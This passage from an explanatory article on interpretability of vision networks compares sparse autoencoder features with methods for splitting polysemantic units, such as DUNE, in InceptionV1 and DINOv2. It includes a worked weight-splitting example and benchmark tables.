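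With 16 features per unit, the five autoencoders have around 46,000 features for 2,892 units. The paper describes only a few of them. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, features respond to complex geometric shapes. In the same branch of mixed4b, they respond to animals in particular positions or orientations, and by mixed4d and mixed4e many are specific to a species. Colour features in mixed4d are mostly in the 1×1 branch.

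One circuit resembles the dog-head circuit from *Zoom In*. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed a more general animal feature in mixed4c, which contributes to features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. Finding a similar arrangement with a different method supports the original finding, although the paper presents just one example and the researcher already knew about the earlier work.

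The paper also cites a 2024 blog post in which Gorton applied autoencoders to mixed5b, the layer whose units the 2017 appendix had described as nearly meaningless. She found interpretable features in the layer and a circuit connecting it to mixed5a. This suggests that mixed5b contains meaningful features, but that they are hard to identify from its individual units.

### Splitting one unit at a time

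Sparse autoencoders replace the whole list of units, while other methods keep the list and try to split only the units that respond to several things.

O'Mahony and colleagues sort a unit's top photographs into groups, then average the layer's activity within each group to get a new direction. This splits a unit in Inception V3 into directions for apples and sports. They showed eight people sets of photographs for the new directions and asked them to pick out the one that belonged to a different direction. Everyone chose correctly every time, and people agreed with the suggested labels 97 per cent of the time. But the odd photograph often came from another of the same unit's groups, which the method had made as different as it could. The test therefore shows that people can easily tell the groups apart, but it doesn't show that the network uses them separately.

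Gupta and Kumar's index is supposed to find the units that need splitting, but its rankings are not very stable. It normally uses the 50 image patches that most excite a unit. With 40 patches, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. For the part of the index that measures whether each group has a distinct description, switching text programs gave a correlation of about 0.21. The paper also gives two very different figures, 0.599 and 0.987, for how well the index separates real units from randomized data, where 0.5 is chance. A researcher could use the index to find candidates but would still have to look at each unit.

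In 2025 Hesse and colleagues described a way to divide a unit's weights among several new ones without changing the network's output. It needs labelled photographs and leaves one extra piece that is hard to interpret. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the places in a large set of photographs where the unit responds most strongly.
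2. Calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each of these responses.
3. Group the responses with similar contributions. The grouping program chooses the number of groups itself.
4. Make a new subunit for each group. If an input clearly matters more to some groups than to others, their subunits receive its whole weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

If $w$ is the unit's original list of weights, $w^{(c)}$ the list for subunit $c$, and $q$ the activity in the previous layer, then:

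$$w=\sum_c w^{(c)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_c \langle w^{(c)},q\rangle=\langle w,q\rangle$$

The unit's constant is divided in a similar way. Adding the subunits together therefore always gives the original value, before any negative value becomes zero. The following invented weights show how the method could split a unit that responds to cats and cars:

| Input | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
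|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shiny metal | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Curved edges | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an image of a cat scores 1 for eyes, 1 for whiskers and 0.5 for curved edges. The original unit's value is 6, with 5.5 coming from the cat subunit and 0.5 from the car subunit. An image of a car that scores 1 for shiny metal and 1 for curved edges also produces a value of 6, but 5 of that comes from the car subunit. The subunits' values therefore distinguish the two images, even though the original unit's value is the same for both.

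Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders and other methods on the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Most methods could produce up to eight features per unit. They measured how similar a feature's top images were to one another, how well a single concept predicted the feature's response to a large set of images, and how accurately photographs could still be classified from the network's activity after each method had rewritten it.

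| Method | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

By the first measure, the basic autoencoder was worse than the original units, so learned features are not always clearer than the units they replace. The newer autoencoders improved on the units but lost some accuracy because they only approximate the layer. DUNE scored best on both measures of clarity and kept the original accuracy, as its design guarantees. But a panel of three AI models that judged the top images ranked DUNE second, behind an older factorization method that lost about six points of accuracy.

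Splitting units solves only part of the problem that superposition creates. The method works on each unit separately, so if several dog units carry the same car signal, it could produce a car subunit for each of them. The car feature would still be spread across several subunits, although each would have a clearer name. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy. They could remove the duplicates, but this would no longer preserve the network's output exactly. The subunits are also less tidy than an autoencoder's features, because they can have negative values and respond weakly to many images.

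### Would a catalogue of features be better?

A catalogue of learned features would probably describe InceptionV1 more completely. It could include the missing curve detectors and separate fur boundaries from boundaries in general. The blind comparison in a vision transformer also favoured an autoencoder's features over single units.

But researchers still name features by looking at pictures and photographs, so the old problems with names remain. *Uncovering Branch specialization* describes the general animal feature in mixed4c as a detector for animals' faces in one passage and as a detector for animals near the bottom of the image in another. A face detector should respond wherever the face is, while a detector for animals near the bottom should respond even to an animal's legs there. Moving an animal around the image, or covering its face, would help decide between the two descriptions.

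The "sports" direction in Inception V3 has a similar problem. Its optimized picture shows large green areas that look like playing fields, so it may detect grass more than sport. Separating apples from sports made the unit easier to describe, but it is still unclear whether "sports" is the right label for the second direction.

Pictures of learned features are not always easier to read than pictures of units. Those for features in mixed4a to mixed4e tend to be very abstract, and the researcher relied on photographs to interpret them. No published test has shown whether people can predict the responses of InceptionV1's learned features better than those of its units, so the doubts about the older pictures apply to these too.

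The number of entries is another difficulty. At five minutes each, looking at the 2,892 units from mixed4a to mixed4e would take about 240 hours, and looking at the roughly 46,000 features would take more than 3,800. *Uncovering Branch specialization* suggests automatic naming as a next step, but Network Dissection showed that a program's vocabulary and its way of checking names limit how good those names can be.

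Features also lack the fixed numbers that units have. A feature's number applies only to one autoencoder, and training another may produce a different set of features. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests, the features from repeated runs of one autoencoder designed for stability had an average similarity of about 87 per cent, and the other autoencoders scored lower. A catalogue would therefore have to publish the autoencoder along with the feature names. The copy of the network also matters, because Gorton found that the version of InceptionV1 in Lucent, the library that many people now use to make the pictures, differed from the original in one normalization step, which changed the network's behaviour significantly.

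Subunits are easier to add to an existing catalogue because each one belongs to a numbered unit. The entry for mixed4e:55 could keep its address and list cats and cars separately. DUNE currently works only for 1×1 filters and similar layers, which excludes the larger filters in InceptionV1. But the first 256 units of mixed4e come from its 1×1 branch, so the method could be tried unchanged on mixed4e:55.
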